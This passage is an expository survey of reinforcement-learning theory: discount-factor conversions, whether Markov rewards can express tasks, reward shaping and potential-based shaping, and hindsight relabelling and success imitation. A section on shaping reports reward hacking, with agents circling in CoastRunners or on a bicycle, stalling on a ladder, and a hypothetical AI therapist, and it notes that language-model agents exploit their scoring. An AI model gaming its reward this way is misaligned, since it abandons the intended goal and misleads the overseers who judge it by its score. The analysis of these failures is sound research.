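With γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.5, the effective discount factor γγ′ is 0.45. The normalised return is still 0.30 for the safe plan but 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 for investing. Multiplying both by the common factor of about 0.091 gives 0.027 and 0.020, so the safe plan is now better. Investing is better only if γγ′ is above 0.6, which at γ = 0.9 requires γ′ to be above two thirds.

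Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem by setting γ′ to 1. We can also adjust the continuation probability instead, since only the product γγ′ affects the ranking. If an algorithm has to use γ′ = 0.95 and we want an effective discount factor of 0.9, we can build the new problem with a continuation probability of 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947.

### A goal that isn't in the original world

The success state has no location in the river or the gridworld, and the probability of reaching it can differ from the probability of reaching a goal located there. If we convert the occupancy reward for routes A and B at γ = 0.9, the success probabilities are the returns from the earlier table, 0.368 and 0.135. Route B always reaches the goal in the original problem, but after the conversion 86.5% of its runs end in the failure state, mostly because the process stops before the agent reaches the goal. The converted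 problem therefore favours the faster route over the more certain one, just as the discounted reward does.

The best success probability is also usually below 1, because an agent would have to earn the highest possible reward on every step to succeed with certainty. In the investment example, the best plan succeeds 45% of the time, so no policy is goal-reaching, even though investing is optimal.

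The success probability also depends on how we scale the rewards. The rewards in the investment example run from 0 to 0.5, and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 raises the success probabilities to 0.60 and 0.90. The plans and their order stay the same, so we learn little about how well an agent is doing from a success probability of 0.90 unless we also know the best probability available.

### Same optimum, harder learning

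Two problems with the same optimal policies can differ greatly in how easy they are to learn. Zheng and colleagues tested this on Cliff Walking, a gridworld with 48 cells. The agent earns 0 for reaching the goal, −100 for stepping onto a cliff and −1 for any other step.

Rescaling turns these rewards into 1, 0.99 and 0, which leaves very little difference between reaching the goal and wandering safely. At γ = 0.9, an agent that wanders forever has a success probability of 0.99, and one that reaches the goal in 10 steps and stays there has a success probability of 0.9935. We would need about 5,400 runs of each to separate their success rates by two standard errors. In the original gridworld, the two agents' returns are −10 and −6.5, so one run of each is enough if moves always work as intended.

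Zheng and colleagues trained Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates optimal action values from experience, on 100,000 recorded steps from the original gridworld. They trained four algorithms designed for goal-reaching or shortest-path problems on 100,000 steps from the converted one. They then measured how often each agent reached the goal in the original gridworld. The Q-learning agent soon reached it every time, and the other four struggled to match it. One of the four algorithms treated states the agent happened to reach as if they had been its goals, but this made little difference, perhaps because the success and failure states are not cells in the grid.

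They attribute the poor results to the extra randomness and the loss of step-by-step feedback. The agent gets feedback from the original reward after every move, but in the converted problem it gets only a success or a failure when the process ends.

The results on RiverSwim were more mixed. The agents gathered their own experience, and Zheng and colleagues measured success in the converted problem. Q-learning on the original rewards learned faster on short rivers. On longer rivers with longer time horizons, a goal-conditioned version of Q-learning did as well or better, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to better exploration. This is weak evidence, because the experiments used only five random seeds and one family of small problems. They also say that their experiments don't yet favour using goal-reaching algorithms for general reward problems.

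### Older versions of the conversion

Zwick and Paterson (1996) used almost the same construction much earlier for games in which two players move a token around a graph and each move has a weight, discounted over time. They scaled the weights to lie between 0 and 1 and gave every move a probability 1 − γ of ending the game in one of two final states, the 1-sink and the 0-sink. One player tries to get the token to the 1-sink, and that player's chance of winning equals the value of the original discounted game.

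The original games had no random moves. Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games*, extended the construction to games whose actions have random outcomes. They wanted to compare how hard different kinds of games are to solve, so they needed a conversion that preserved the optimal strategies.

The printed formula seems to contain an error. It uses β for the discount factor, but the token moves on with probability 1 − β and stops with probability β. At β = 0.9, this would give an effective discount factor of 0.1, and the safe plan would beat investing, 0.30 to 0.05. Swapping β and 1 − β in the formula fixes the error.

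The conversion to a stochastic shortest path problem needs only one final state. Zheng and colleagues cite a 1996 book by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis for it, and the lecture notes *Chapter 3 Discounted cost MDPs* describe the same method. The agent again moves on with probability γ, and otherwise it enters the final state, where it incurs no further cost. Every policy ends there, so only the costs incurred along the way distinguish good policies from bad ones.

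If we set the cost of each step to 1 − r in the investment example, the expected total cost is 7 for the safe plan and 5.5 for investing. These are ten times the failure probabilities of 0.70 and 0.55, so the two conversions agree. But the agent still gets feedback on every step in the shortest-path version, and only at the end in the success-state version.

The shortest-path version doesn't need rescaled rewards either. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, allow costs to be positive or negative, so we can use −r as the cost, which gives totals of −3 and −4.5. Because every policy reaches the final state, their strongest guarantee applies. If we start from any estimate of the lowest expected costs and repeatedly update it with the equation for J*, the estimate converges to the correct costs at a geometric rate.

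### Can a reward pick out the right policies?

All these conversions take the reward as given. Agent designers often have the opposite problem. They know which behaviour they would accept and need a reward that produces it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether such a reward always exists.

They describe a task as a set of acceptable deterministic policies. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies are optimal from the starting state and every other deterministic policy earns less. The reward must be *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They prove that for some tasks no such reward exists.

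One counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent has to choose a different action in each state. In a simple version, the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. The policy "1, 2" takes action 1 in the left state and action 2 in the right state. The acceptable policies are "1, 2" and "2, 1", and the unacceptable ones are "1, 1" and "2, 2".

The two acceptable policies together use each action once in each state, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Both pairs therefore have the same total return. If both acceptable policies earn 10, the unacceptable ones must average 10, so they can't both earn less. The agent's choice in the right state should depend on its choice in the left state, but a Markov reward scores the two choices separately.

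The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for a similar reason. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. If all four are optimal, then every direction is optimal in every cell, so a policy that zigzags is also optimal.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states that a set of policies is the optimal set for some reward exactly when it contains every policy that uses only allowed actions, listed for each state, including all mixtures of them. Given such a list, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly those policies optimal. Conversely, all optimal policies for a reward share the same optimal action values, so the optimal actions in each state form the list. No Markov reward can therefore make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be optimal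 too.

### Any route to the exit

This rule has an awkward consequence for reaching a goal. Suppose an agent starts at random in one of two rooms. In each room, it can leave through an exit or go to the other room. A designer who only wants the agent to get out should accept every policy that reaches the exit. The table gives the expected returns under a reward of 1 for leaving:

| In room 1 | In room 2 | Reaches the exit | Return, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 1 |
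|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | Exit | Always | 1 | 1 |
| Exit | Other room | Always | 0.95 | 1 |
| Other room | Exit | Always | 0.95 | 1 |
| Other room | Other room | Never | 0 | 0 |

With γ below 1, no Markov reward can make exactly the first three policies optimal. If all three were optimal, going to the other room would be an optimal action in both rooms. Under discounting, any policy that takes only optimal actions is optimal, so walking back and forth forever would be optimal too.

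Abel and colleagues have an example with the same pattern, in which three out of four policies are acceptable. They show that it can be solved by requiring only that every acceptable policy earn more than every unacceptable one, without requiring all acceptable policies to earn the same. The discounted arrival reward meets this looser requirement in the two rooms, where the acceptable policies earn at least 0.95 and the other earns 0. The looser requirement doesn't help when the agent has to choose a different action in each state, because the two acceptable policies together earn the same total as the two unacceptable ones.

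Without discounting, the plain arrival reward gives all three acceptable policies a return of 1 and the fourth a return of 0, as the designer wanted. This works because, with γ = 1, a policy made entirely of optimal actions need not be optimal, which is also why an agent can stall in the corridor.

In another of their counterexamples, which is less troubling, the designer wants a particular action in a state that the agent never visits, so no reward for that action can affect the return. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats a preference between policies as a preference between the outcomes they produce. On that view the designer has no preference to express here, because policies that differ only in that state produce the same outcomes.

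### Finding a reward when one exists

For any finite environment, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward, or reports that none exists, in polynomial time. It compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them by a single action. For each policy, it calculates how often the agent visits each state, then looks for rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and the others worse. The designer has to know the environment, though. Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward for all of them.

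They also tested how common inexpressible tasks are, mostly in random environments with four states and three actions. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real tasks are not random sets of policies, so we can't infer from these shares how often designers would run into the problem.

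A designer can get round the limit if the reward can be more than a single number based on the current state. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards with several components can characterise any set of deterministic policies, although it gives no algorithm for finding those rewards. Adding memory to the state can also help. For example, if the state records the agent's first direction, a designer can penalise any later move in a different direction.

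*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that Markov rewards and linear temporal logic can each express some ranking of policies that the other cannot. In linear temporal logic, a designer writes a formula that the agent's whole trajectory should satisfy.

Even when a suitable reward exists, the obvious reward may not be suitable. Abel and colleagues used a small gridworld with a flag to reach and a fire to avoid, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. They counted only two very cautious policies as acceptable. Under these policies, an agent next to the fire chooses a move at right angles to the way forward, which can't take it into the fire, and relies on slipping to make progress. With a reward from the algorithm, Q-learning quickly learned one of the two policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the flag and −1 for the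 fire, Q-learning came close but didn't match either, because that reward makes different policies optimal.

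## A reward for steps along the way, and an agent that never arrives

An agent that gets a reward only at the goal has no reward to learn from until it first arrives, and on a long route that can take a huge number of attempts. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, such as picking up a key or passing a checkpoint. These extra rewards can change which policy is optimal, in the worst case to one that never reaches the goal.

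### A bonus worth circling for

Suppose the corridor agent, which earns 1 for reaching cell 5, also gets a bonus of 0.2 every time it steps into cell 2. The designer wants to encourage it to leave cell 1. But the agent can step back and collect the bonus again, on every second step. With γ = 0.9, moving between cells 1 and 2 forever has a return of

0.2 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.2 / (1 − 0.81) = 1.05

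The direct route to the goal is worth 0.729, or 0.929 with the one bonus the agent picks up on the way. Circling therefore maximises reward, but an agent that circles never reaches the goal.

Even an agent that starts near the goal may turn back. From cell 3, going on to the goal is worth 0.9, while stepping back into cell 2 and circling from there is worth 1.05. Going on to the goal is better only from cell 4.

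Route A, the fast route with a dead end, also made an optimal agent miss the goal. Raising γ towards 1 fixed that, but here it makes the problem worse. Circling beats the direct route whenever the bonus is above γ(1 − γ²), which falls from 0.171 at γ = 0.9 to about 0.02 at γ = 0.99. Without discounting, any positive bonus gives circling an infinite return. Lowering γ helps only up to a point. With a bonus of 0.2, the direct route is optimal for γ between about 0.21 and 0.88, and below that range the goal's reward is discounted too heavily to count for much.

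### Treating means as ends

In the corridor, the bonus was large compared with the reward for arriving. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a much smaller bonus can be enough. They distinguish terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which a person wants as a means to something else. Their example has one state for each kind of goal, plus a "common state" where the agent normally spends most of its time.

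| State | Reward | "Stay" leads to | "Move" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Common state | Instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise common state |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | M | Common state | Common state |

The probability ε is small and the reward M is large. There is no discounting, and the agent runs forever, so Marklund and colleagues score a policy by its average reward per step.

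With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at each of the two goals. It earns 19 in 102 steps, an average of 0.186 per step, the highest possible. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal averages −1 per step, the lowest possible.

Suppose the designer trains the agent on a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the true one that differs only at the instrumental goal, where it gives M/20 = 1 instead of −1. Under the proxy, always moving averages 21/102 ≈ 0.206, while staying at the instrumental goal averages 1. The agent that does best on the proxy therefore settles at the instrumental goal, where it gets the lowest possible average true reward and never visits the terminal goal again.

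In general, for staying to be optimal, the proxy reward at the instrumental goal must be above εM/(1 + ε), provided the other two rewards are unchanged. In this example that threshold is 0.198, about 1% of M. The example depends on the terminal goal being hard to get back to. At ε = 1/15, the threshold would be M/16, so a proxy reward of M/20 would not be enough.

A designer who rewards the instrumental goal usually does so because of what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues capture this with the *value* of a state, which measures how much better off an agent is for starting there, assuming it acts optimally afterwards. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 18.6 and the terminal goal 19.8. The instrumental goal is worth nearly as much as the terminal one because from there the agent is one step away from earning 20.

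They say that a proxy *conflates* reward and value if, apart from a change of scale or an added constant, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

for some β above 0 and at most 1. With β = 0.1, the instrumental goal gets 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6 = 0.96. Staying there then averages 0.96 on the proxy, while always moving averages about 0.21. In this example any β above about 0.06 has the same effect. Their theorem says that, however small a fixed β is, the best policy on the proxy gets the worst possible true reward if ε is small enough and M is large enough.

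### A flat triangle

Marklund and colleagues also explain the result with geometry. In the long run, every policy spends some share of its time in each of the three states. These shares add up to 1, so we can plot each policy as a point in a triangle where each corner stands for spending all the time in one state.

Policies can reach only a small part of this triangle, because none can spend much time at the terminal goal. The reachable points form a smaller triangle. Two of its corners lie on the base of the large one and represent the policies of always staying in the common state and always staying at the instrumental goal. The third represents always moving. With ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends only 1% of its time at the terminal goal, so the third corner is barely above the base and the smaller triangle is almost flat.

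The average reward is a weighted sum of the shares, so maximising it means going as far as possible in one fixed direction, which leads to a corner of the flat triangle. When M is large, the true reward points almost straight up, towards the terminal goal, and the furthest corner is the agent that always moves. But the triangle's upper edge is nearly horizontal, so tilting the direction slightly towards the instrumental goal makes the other end of that edge the furthest point. The optimum then jumps from one corner to the other without passing through policies that are only slightly worse.

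### Why learned rewards contain value

A proxy reward can also come from people's choices. In a common method, a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. An algorithm then looks for a reward function that explains many such choices. The method assumes that the chance of picking a clip depends only on the total reward collected within each clip.

People also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give the example of a robot that has to reach a treasure in the corner of a grid. If neither clip shows it reaching the treasure, the total reward is zero in both, so the algorithm's model predicts that a person will have no preference. But a person would probably choose the clip in which the robot moves towards the treasure. The algorithm can explain that choice only by giving some reward to the cells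 near the treasure.

Marklund and colleagues model the person as scoring each clip by its total reward plus the value of the state where it ends. If each pair of clips shows two single steps from the same state, the reward in that starting state cancels out, and only the difference in value between the two end states affects the choice. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the algorithm learns a reward equal to the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1). In the three-state example, the best policy for this learned reward stays at the instrumental goal for every ε between 0 and 1, as long as M is above a threshold (about 1.01 at ε = 0.01). With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value.

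An agent that Borja Ibarz and others trained in 2018 on the game Montezuma's Revenge shows the same pattern. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever the valuable outcome can't be repeated often but a step towards it can. They imagine an AI therapist that earns reward each time a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist might keep prompting the patient to resist for short periods and never build up to longer ones.

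The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorems cover only the three-state example and an idealised model of human choice. Marklund and colleagues say their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. Van Roy describes a possible remedy, which is to fit a model of choice with both a reward function and a value function, so that the algorithm doesn't have to attribute everything to reward. Even then, a small error in separating the two could matter, as the example with β = 0.1 shows.

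### The boat and the bicycle

Agents also got stuck in loops when people wrote the rewards by hand. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the course and get no points directly for progress round it. The OpenAI team assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

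According to OpenAI, no boat that completes the course normally can score as much as the one that circled. Finishing normally was therefore not the best possible policy, though circling may not have been either. Language-model agents can exploit their scoring in similar ways.

In an older case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. As Marklund and colleagues retell it, the agent received reward for moving closer to the goal, and it learned to ride in circles without ever getting there. If an agent is rewarded for moving closer and not penalised for moving away, it gains reward on every lap.

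### Charging for the way back

The bicycle suggests a remedy, which is to charge the agent for moving away as well as paying it for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly how large the charge has to be. The designer gives every state a number, its *potential* Φ, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. On each step from state s to state s′, the agent receives the usual reward plus

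F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. To see what it does to the return, add up the extra rewards along a trajectory through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last, so after n steps the total is

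γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

With γ below 1 and finitely many states, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. Over an endless run, the extra rewards therefore add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so regret and the ranking of policies stay the same. In each state s, the optimal value of every action falls by Φ(s), so the set of optimal actions doesn't change either.

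In the corridor, we can replace the bonus with a potential of 0.2 in cell 2 and 0 everywhere else. Stepping into cell 2 now gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and stepping out gives −0.2. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × −0.2 = −0.18, which cancels the gain. An agent that circles between cells 1 and 2 has a return of 0, while the direct route again has a return of 0.729.

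A loop can still look worthwhile if we count only the extra rewards. Suppose the potential is minus the number of steps to the goal. An agent that keeps stepping left against the wall in cell 1 then earns 0.9 × (−4) + 4 = 0.4 on every step, which adds up to 4 over an endless run with discounting. The direct route earns extra rewards of 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, which also add up to 4 after discounting. But only the agent that takes the direct route gets the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

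The guarantee holds only if γ is below 1 or, without discounting, every run ends up in a final state. If an episode ends at the goal, the goal's potential must be zero, because otherwise the last term of the sum is left over. A time limit can also leave a term over. If the episode stops after three steps with the agent in cell 2, the agent keeps 0.9³ × 0.2 = 0.146 that no later step subtracts.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if an extra reward does not have this form, adding it makes a suboptimal policy look optimal for some choice of transitions and rewards. Only rewards of this form are therefore safe for a designer who knows nothing about the environment. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular environment. For example, at γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.1 for entering cell 2 leaves the direct route optimal because the bonus is below the threshold of 0.171.

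Shaping can speed up learning because a good potential gives the agent information about distant rewards straight away. The ideal potential is the highest expected return available from each state. With this potential in the corridor, stepping right from cell 3 earns an immediate reward of 0 and stepping left earns −0.171, so an agent could choose correctly without looking further ahead. Nobody knows these values before solving the problem, but a rough estimate can still help. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner given the shaping reward makes the same updates as one without it whose initial action values are raised by the potential.

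Value is therefore safe to use as a potential, even though using it as a reward can be disastrous. In the three-state example, if the designer rewards the agent for being in a valuable state, it can keep collecting reward by staying at the instrumental goal. If the designer rewards only changes in value, the agent gets no extra reward for staying. Small errors may still matter in practice. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Bradley Knox and others (2024) that uses the *advantage*, an action's optimal value minus the value of the state, as a reward. This preserves the optimal policies when the advantage is exact, but agents trained on learned approximations of it did poorly in a set of episodic tasks.

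### Paying only once

Giving each bonus only once per episode also stops the agent from circling. The state then has to record which bonuses the agent has already collected. The table compares the options in the corridor at γ = 0.9.

| Extra reward | Return of the direct route | Return of circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.729 | 0 |
| 0.2 on every entry to cell 2 | 0.929 | 1.053 |
| 0.2 on the first entry only | 0.929 | 0.200 |
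| Potential of 0.2 in cell 2 | 0.729 | 0 |

Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, studied how much time one-off rewards save. They used value iteration, which starts with a value of zero everywhere and repeatedly recalculates each state's value from those of its neighbours. The effect of a reward spreads one step each round, so with a reward only at the goal, the number of rounds needed equals the distance from the start to the goal. If every path must pass the same subgoals in the same order, rewarding them reduces this number to the longest gap between consecutive subgoals. In their example grid, it fell from 8 rounds to 3, and the agent still took the shortest path.

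When several paths have different subgoals, rewarding those subgoals may help the agent learn faster but lead it to take a longer route. Zhai and colleagues tested this in small mazes with locked doors, giving a reward of 2 for each key picked up and each door opened, and 10 for the goal. In a maze with three doors, all 100 agents trained with Q-learning reached the goal after 80 episodes, compared with 10 when only the goal earned a reward.

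Zhai and colleagues trained agents in a maze with four doors, where the shortest route to the goal took 12 steps but passed the fewest doors. After 3,150 episodes with a goal reward of 10, all the agents took a 24-step route to the goal and earned 12 from keys and doors. When the goal reward was raised to 1,000, the agents took 12.2 steps on average and earned about 4.5 along the way. At γ = 0.9, arriving 12 steps sooner adds about 2.3 to the discounted return if the goal reward is 10, but about 225 if it is 1,000. Both groups always reached the goal, so a test that checked only for arrival would have missed the difference.

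Agents did much worse with rewards they could collect repeatedly. In a small version of Pac-Man, the agent got 10 for winning, −10 for losing and 1 for each food pellet, and won 98.4% of games after 2,500 training episodes. When it also got 1 for each step it survived, it won only 12.9%, because it concentrated on dodging the ghost and neglected the food. Zhai and colleagues recommend keeping repeatable rewards small. They cite OpenAI's Dota 2 agents, which got 5 for a win and at least 2.25 for destroying a tower, but only 0.006 for gaining gold.

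### Rewards from predicted futures

A designer can't write a potential or a list of subgoals by hand for every possible goal. *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (Venugopal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds the extra reward from recorded behaviour. A generative model trained on the recordings predicts future states, using the discounted occupancy of the policy that produced the recordings. The reward for an action is minus the average squared distance between the predicted states and the goal, which the method estimates from the model without sampling whole futures. A standard algorithm then trains a goal-conditioned policy on the same recordings.

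Venugopal and colleagues tested the method on 13 simulated tasks, including walking a four-legged robot through mazes and moving blocks with a robot arm. The average success rate was 44.2%, compared with 20.0% for the same base algorithm rewarded only at the goal. The best of the other methods, which finds shortest paths on a graph built from the recordings, averaged 35.8%. In the largest maze the success rate rose from 0% to 56%, although a method that sets itself intermediate targets reached 72% there. When they based the reward on the current straight-line distance to the goal instead of on predicted futures, success in that maze fell to 3%.

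They attribute the improvement to better value estimates far from the goal. With a reward only at the goal, values far away are tiny and close together, so a small error can make a step forward look like a step back. When they added small random errors to the values along expert routes, such reversals happened about a tenth as often with their reward.

Venugopal and colleagues also prove that their reward keeps the shortest path optimal, but they need a different proof from the one for potential-based shaping because their reward is not a difference of potentials. They assume that every action has a single certain outcome, that the recorded behaviour preserves the order of states by distance from the goal, and that states fewer steps from the goal are always closer to it in a straight line. A maze can easily break the last assumption, since a spot just behind a wall may be close to the goal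 but many steps away. The proof therefore doesn't cover the high success rate in the largest maze, which is an experimental result.

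## Learning to reach goals from relabelled experience

*Hindsight relabelling* lets an agent learn from a failed attempt by treating the state it reached as if it had been the goal. If the corridor agent sets out for cell 5 and finishes in cell 3, the attempt becomes an example of how to get to cell 3. The learning method then has successes to learn from after the first attempt, without the extra rewards that can make an agent go in circles.

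Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, trace hindsight relabelling to a 2017 paper by Marcin Andrychowicz and others, who used it to learn action values. A simpler method, *outcome-conditioned imitation*, needs no reward function. It pairs each recorded state and action with a state that the agent reached later in the same run, and trains a goal-conditioned policy to predict the action from the two states. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) still lists this as one of the two main ways to learn goal-reaching from fixed recordings, along with learning action values for each goal.

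### What the imitator learns

Take one state and one goal. Let β(a) be the share of the time that the recorded agent took action a there, and let Q(a) be the share of those times that it went on to reach the goal. A policy that fits the relabelled data perfectly copies the mix of actions found among the successes. By Bayes' rule, that mix is

π(a) = β(a) × Q(a) / (sum of β × Q over all actions)

Each action's weight is how often the agent tried it times Q(a), how often it then led to the goal. If the method picks the later state at random with discounted probabilities, Q(a) is the discounted occupancy of the goal, which makes it an action value of the recorded behaviour. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues derived this formula in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022).

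Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 attempts, each a single action:

| Action | Times tried | Times it reached the goal | Share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 900 | 180 (20%) | 2/3 |
| b | 100 | 90 (90%) | 1/3 |

The imitator picks action a two-thirds of the time, although b is far better, because the recorded agent tried a much more often. It reaches the goal with probability 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.9 ≈ 0.43, compared with 0.27 for the recorded agent and 0.9 for the optimal policy, which always picks b.

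Only action b is optimal, but imitation gives some probability to every action that has ever succeeded. One round of imitation can therefore reach the optimum only if no other action has ever succeeded.

### How much one round gains

The imitator's success rate is the average of Q² divided by the average of Q, both taken over the recorded agent's choices. In the example this is 0.117/0.27 = 0.43. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the imitator's success rate can't fall below the average of Q, which is the recorded agent's success rate. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* gives this argument in an appendix.

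In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) calculates the gain for tasks with a single definition of success. For a one-step problem, the relative gain equals the variance of Q divided by the square of its average. Here that is 0.0441/0.0729 = 0.605, and raising 0.27 by 60.5% gives 0.43 again. Over several steps, the gain from each state is at least this large. Russo also proves that the same number is the χ² divergence between the new policy and the old one, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. An engineer can therefore estimate the improvement by comparing the two policies before running any new attempts.

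When actions succeed about equally often, the gain almost disappears. In Russo's example, one action succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with 0.505, and the recorded agent picks each one half the time. Imitation raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which closes 1% of the gap to the best policy.

The corridor agent that steps left or right at random is an even clearer case. Every run eventually reaches cell 5, so imitating the successful runs reproduces the random walk exactly. Discounted labels help because they link an action more often with states that follow soon after it. With γ = 0.9 and an agent that stays in cell 5 after arriving, the imitator would step right from cell 3 about 68% of the time, but it would still step left nearly a third of the time.

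*Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) shows that labelling a run with its final state is exactly right if the reward on the last step is 0 at the goal and minus infinity anywhere else. This reward does not penalise detours, so ignoring them is correct. The paper notes that this is rarely the measure of success people care about.

### Repeating the procedure

After one round, the agent can gather new attempts with the improved policy and imitate its successes again. Each round multiplies the odds of choosing b over a by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5:

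| Rounds of imitation | Probability of choosing b | Probability of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.897 |

The policy approaches the optimum of 0.9, so repetition fixes this case. But repetition can be slow when the actions are similar. In Russo's example, the better action would need 230 rounds to reach a probability of 99%. An action that the agent has never tried stays at a probability of zero.

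The result extends to problems with many steps. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that if the agent pursues only one goal while gathering data, and every update is exact, repeated imitation is guaranteed to find the optimal policy for that goal. In that case, repeated imitation is the same as an older reinforcement-learning method that imitates recorded actions in proportion to the reward they led to.

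### When two goals share the same data

A goal-conditioned agent usually practises several goals and learns from all the recordings together. Imitation still does at least as well as the pooled behaviour, but the pooled behaviour ignores which goal the agent was pursuing. It is fairer to compare imitation with the agent's earlier policy for the same goal, and imitation can do worse than that policy.

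Suppose action c leads to goal X 80% of the time and to goal Y otherwise, while action d does the reverse. The agent already behaves optimally, choosing c for X and d for Y, so it succeeds 80% of the time. If it pursues each goal equally often, half the recorded actions are c and half are d. Among the attempts that ended at X, 80% used c and 20% used d. An agent trained to imitate these attempts copies this mix and succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Another round of training produces the same mix, so the success rate stays at 0.68.

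The problem gets much worse if the agent pursues X nine times out of ten. Nearly all the recorded actions are then c, and even most of the attempts that ended at Y used c.

| Rounds of imitation | Success when pursuing X | Success when pursuing Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

After one round, the agent does worse on Y than it would by tossing a coin. Its success rate on Y keeps falling towards 0.2, the lowest possible, while its performance on X recovers. This happens whenever X makes up more than 80% of the practice.

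Eysenbach and colleagues describe each round as two steps. The first averages the policies for all the goals, because the data are pooled, and the second shifts probability towards actions that led to the chosen goal. The second step always helps, but the averaging can lower returns by more than the second step raises them. In their counterexample, with two equally common goals and a continuous range of actions, a single round lowers returns by about 13%. In another, with three goals and three actions, repeated imitation finds the optimal policy for one goal but ends up with worse policies for the other two than it started with. These calculations are exact, so neither more data nor a larger network would help.

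Averaging across goals is harmful when the same state requires different actions for different goals. If the goals require similar actions, pooling gives more reliable estimates, and if the agent visits different states for different goals, there is nothing to average.

### Taking the average back out

Eysenbach and colleagues correct the problem by training a second policy, which imitates all the recorded actions without looking at the goal. The new policy for a goal is then proportional to

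(imitation policy for the goal / average policy) × old policy for the goal

The ratio in brackets is proportional to Q, by the formula for the imitator. Dividing removes the influence of how often the agent tried each action across all goals. In the example with X and Y, an agent that is already optimal now stays optimal. An agent that starts by choosing at random quadruples its odds of picking the right action each round, so its probability of doing so is 0.80, 0.94 and 0.98 after the first three rounds.

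In longer tasks, an action may look poor only because the agent then headed somewhere else, since the ratio reflects how often the action led to the goal when the agent was pursuing any goal afterwards. To prove convergence, Eysenbach and colleagues also discard a relabelled run unless the policy for the new goal would have produced it with nearly the same probability as the policy that did. If the two probabilities differ by at most a fraction ε, the final regret is at most 2γε/(1 − γ)². Returns in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so regret can never exceed 1, and at γ = 0.9 the bound is below 1 only if ε is below about 0.0056. Their main experiments left this filter out, so the proof doesn't cover those results.

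Those results still fit the diagnosis. Eysenbach and colleagues first tested a small navigation task in which the agent pursued one goal nine times as often as another. Plain imitation learned a nearly optimal policy only for the common goal, while the corrected version learned one for both. They then tested five simulated tasks, including opening a door and landing a spacecraft. On the original tasks, the corrected version's median improvement over plain imitation was 3%. It rose to 62% when they restricted the range of goals, and to 149% when the recorded agent had chosen a random inferior action 95% of the time. They suspect that standard benchmarks make plain imitation look better than it is because their data happen to be close to uniform.

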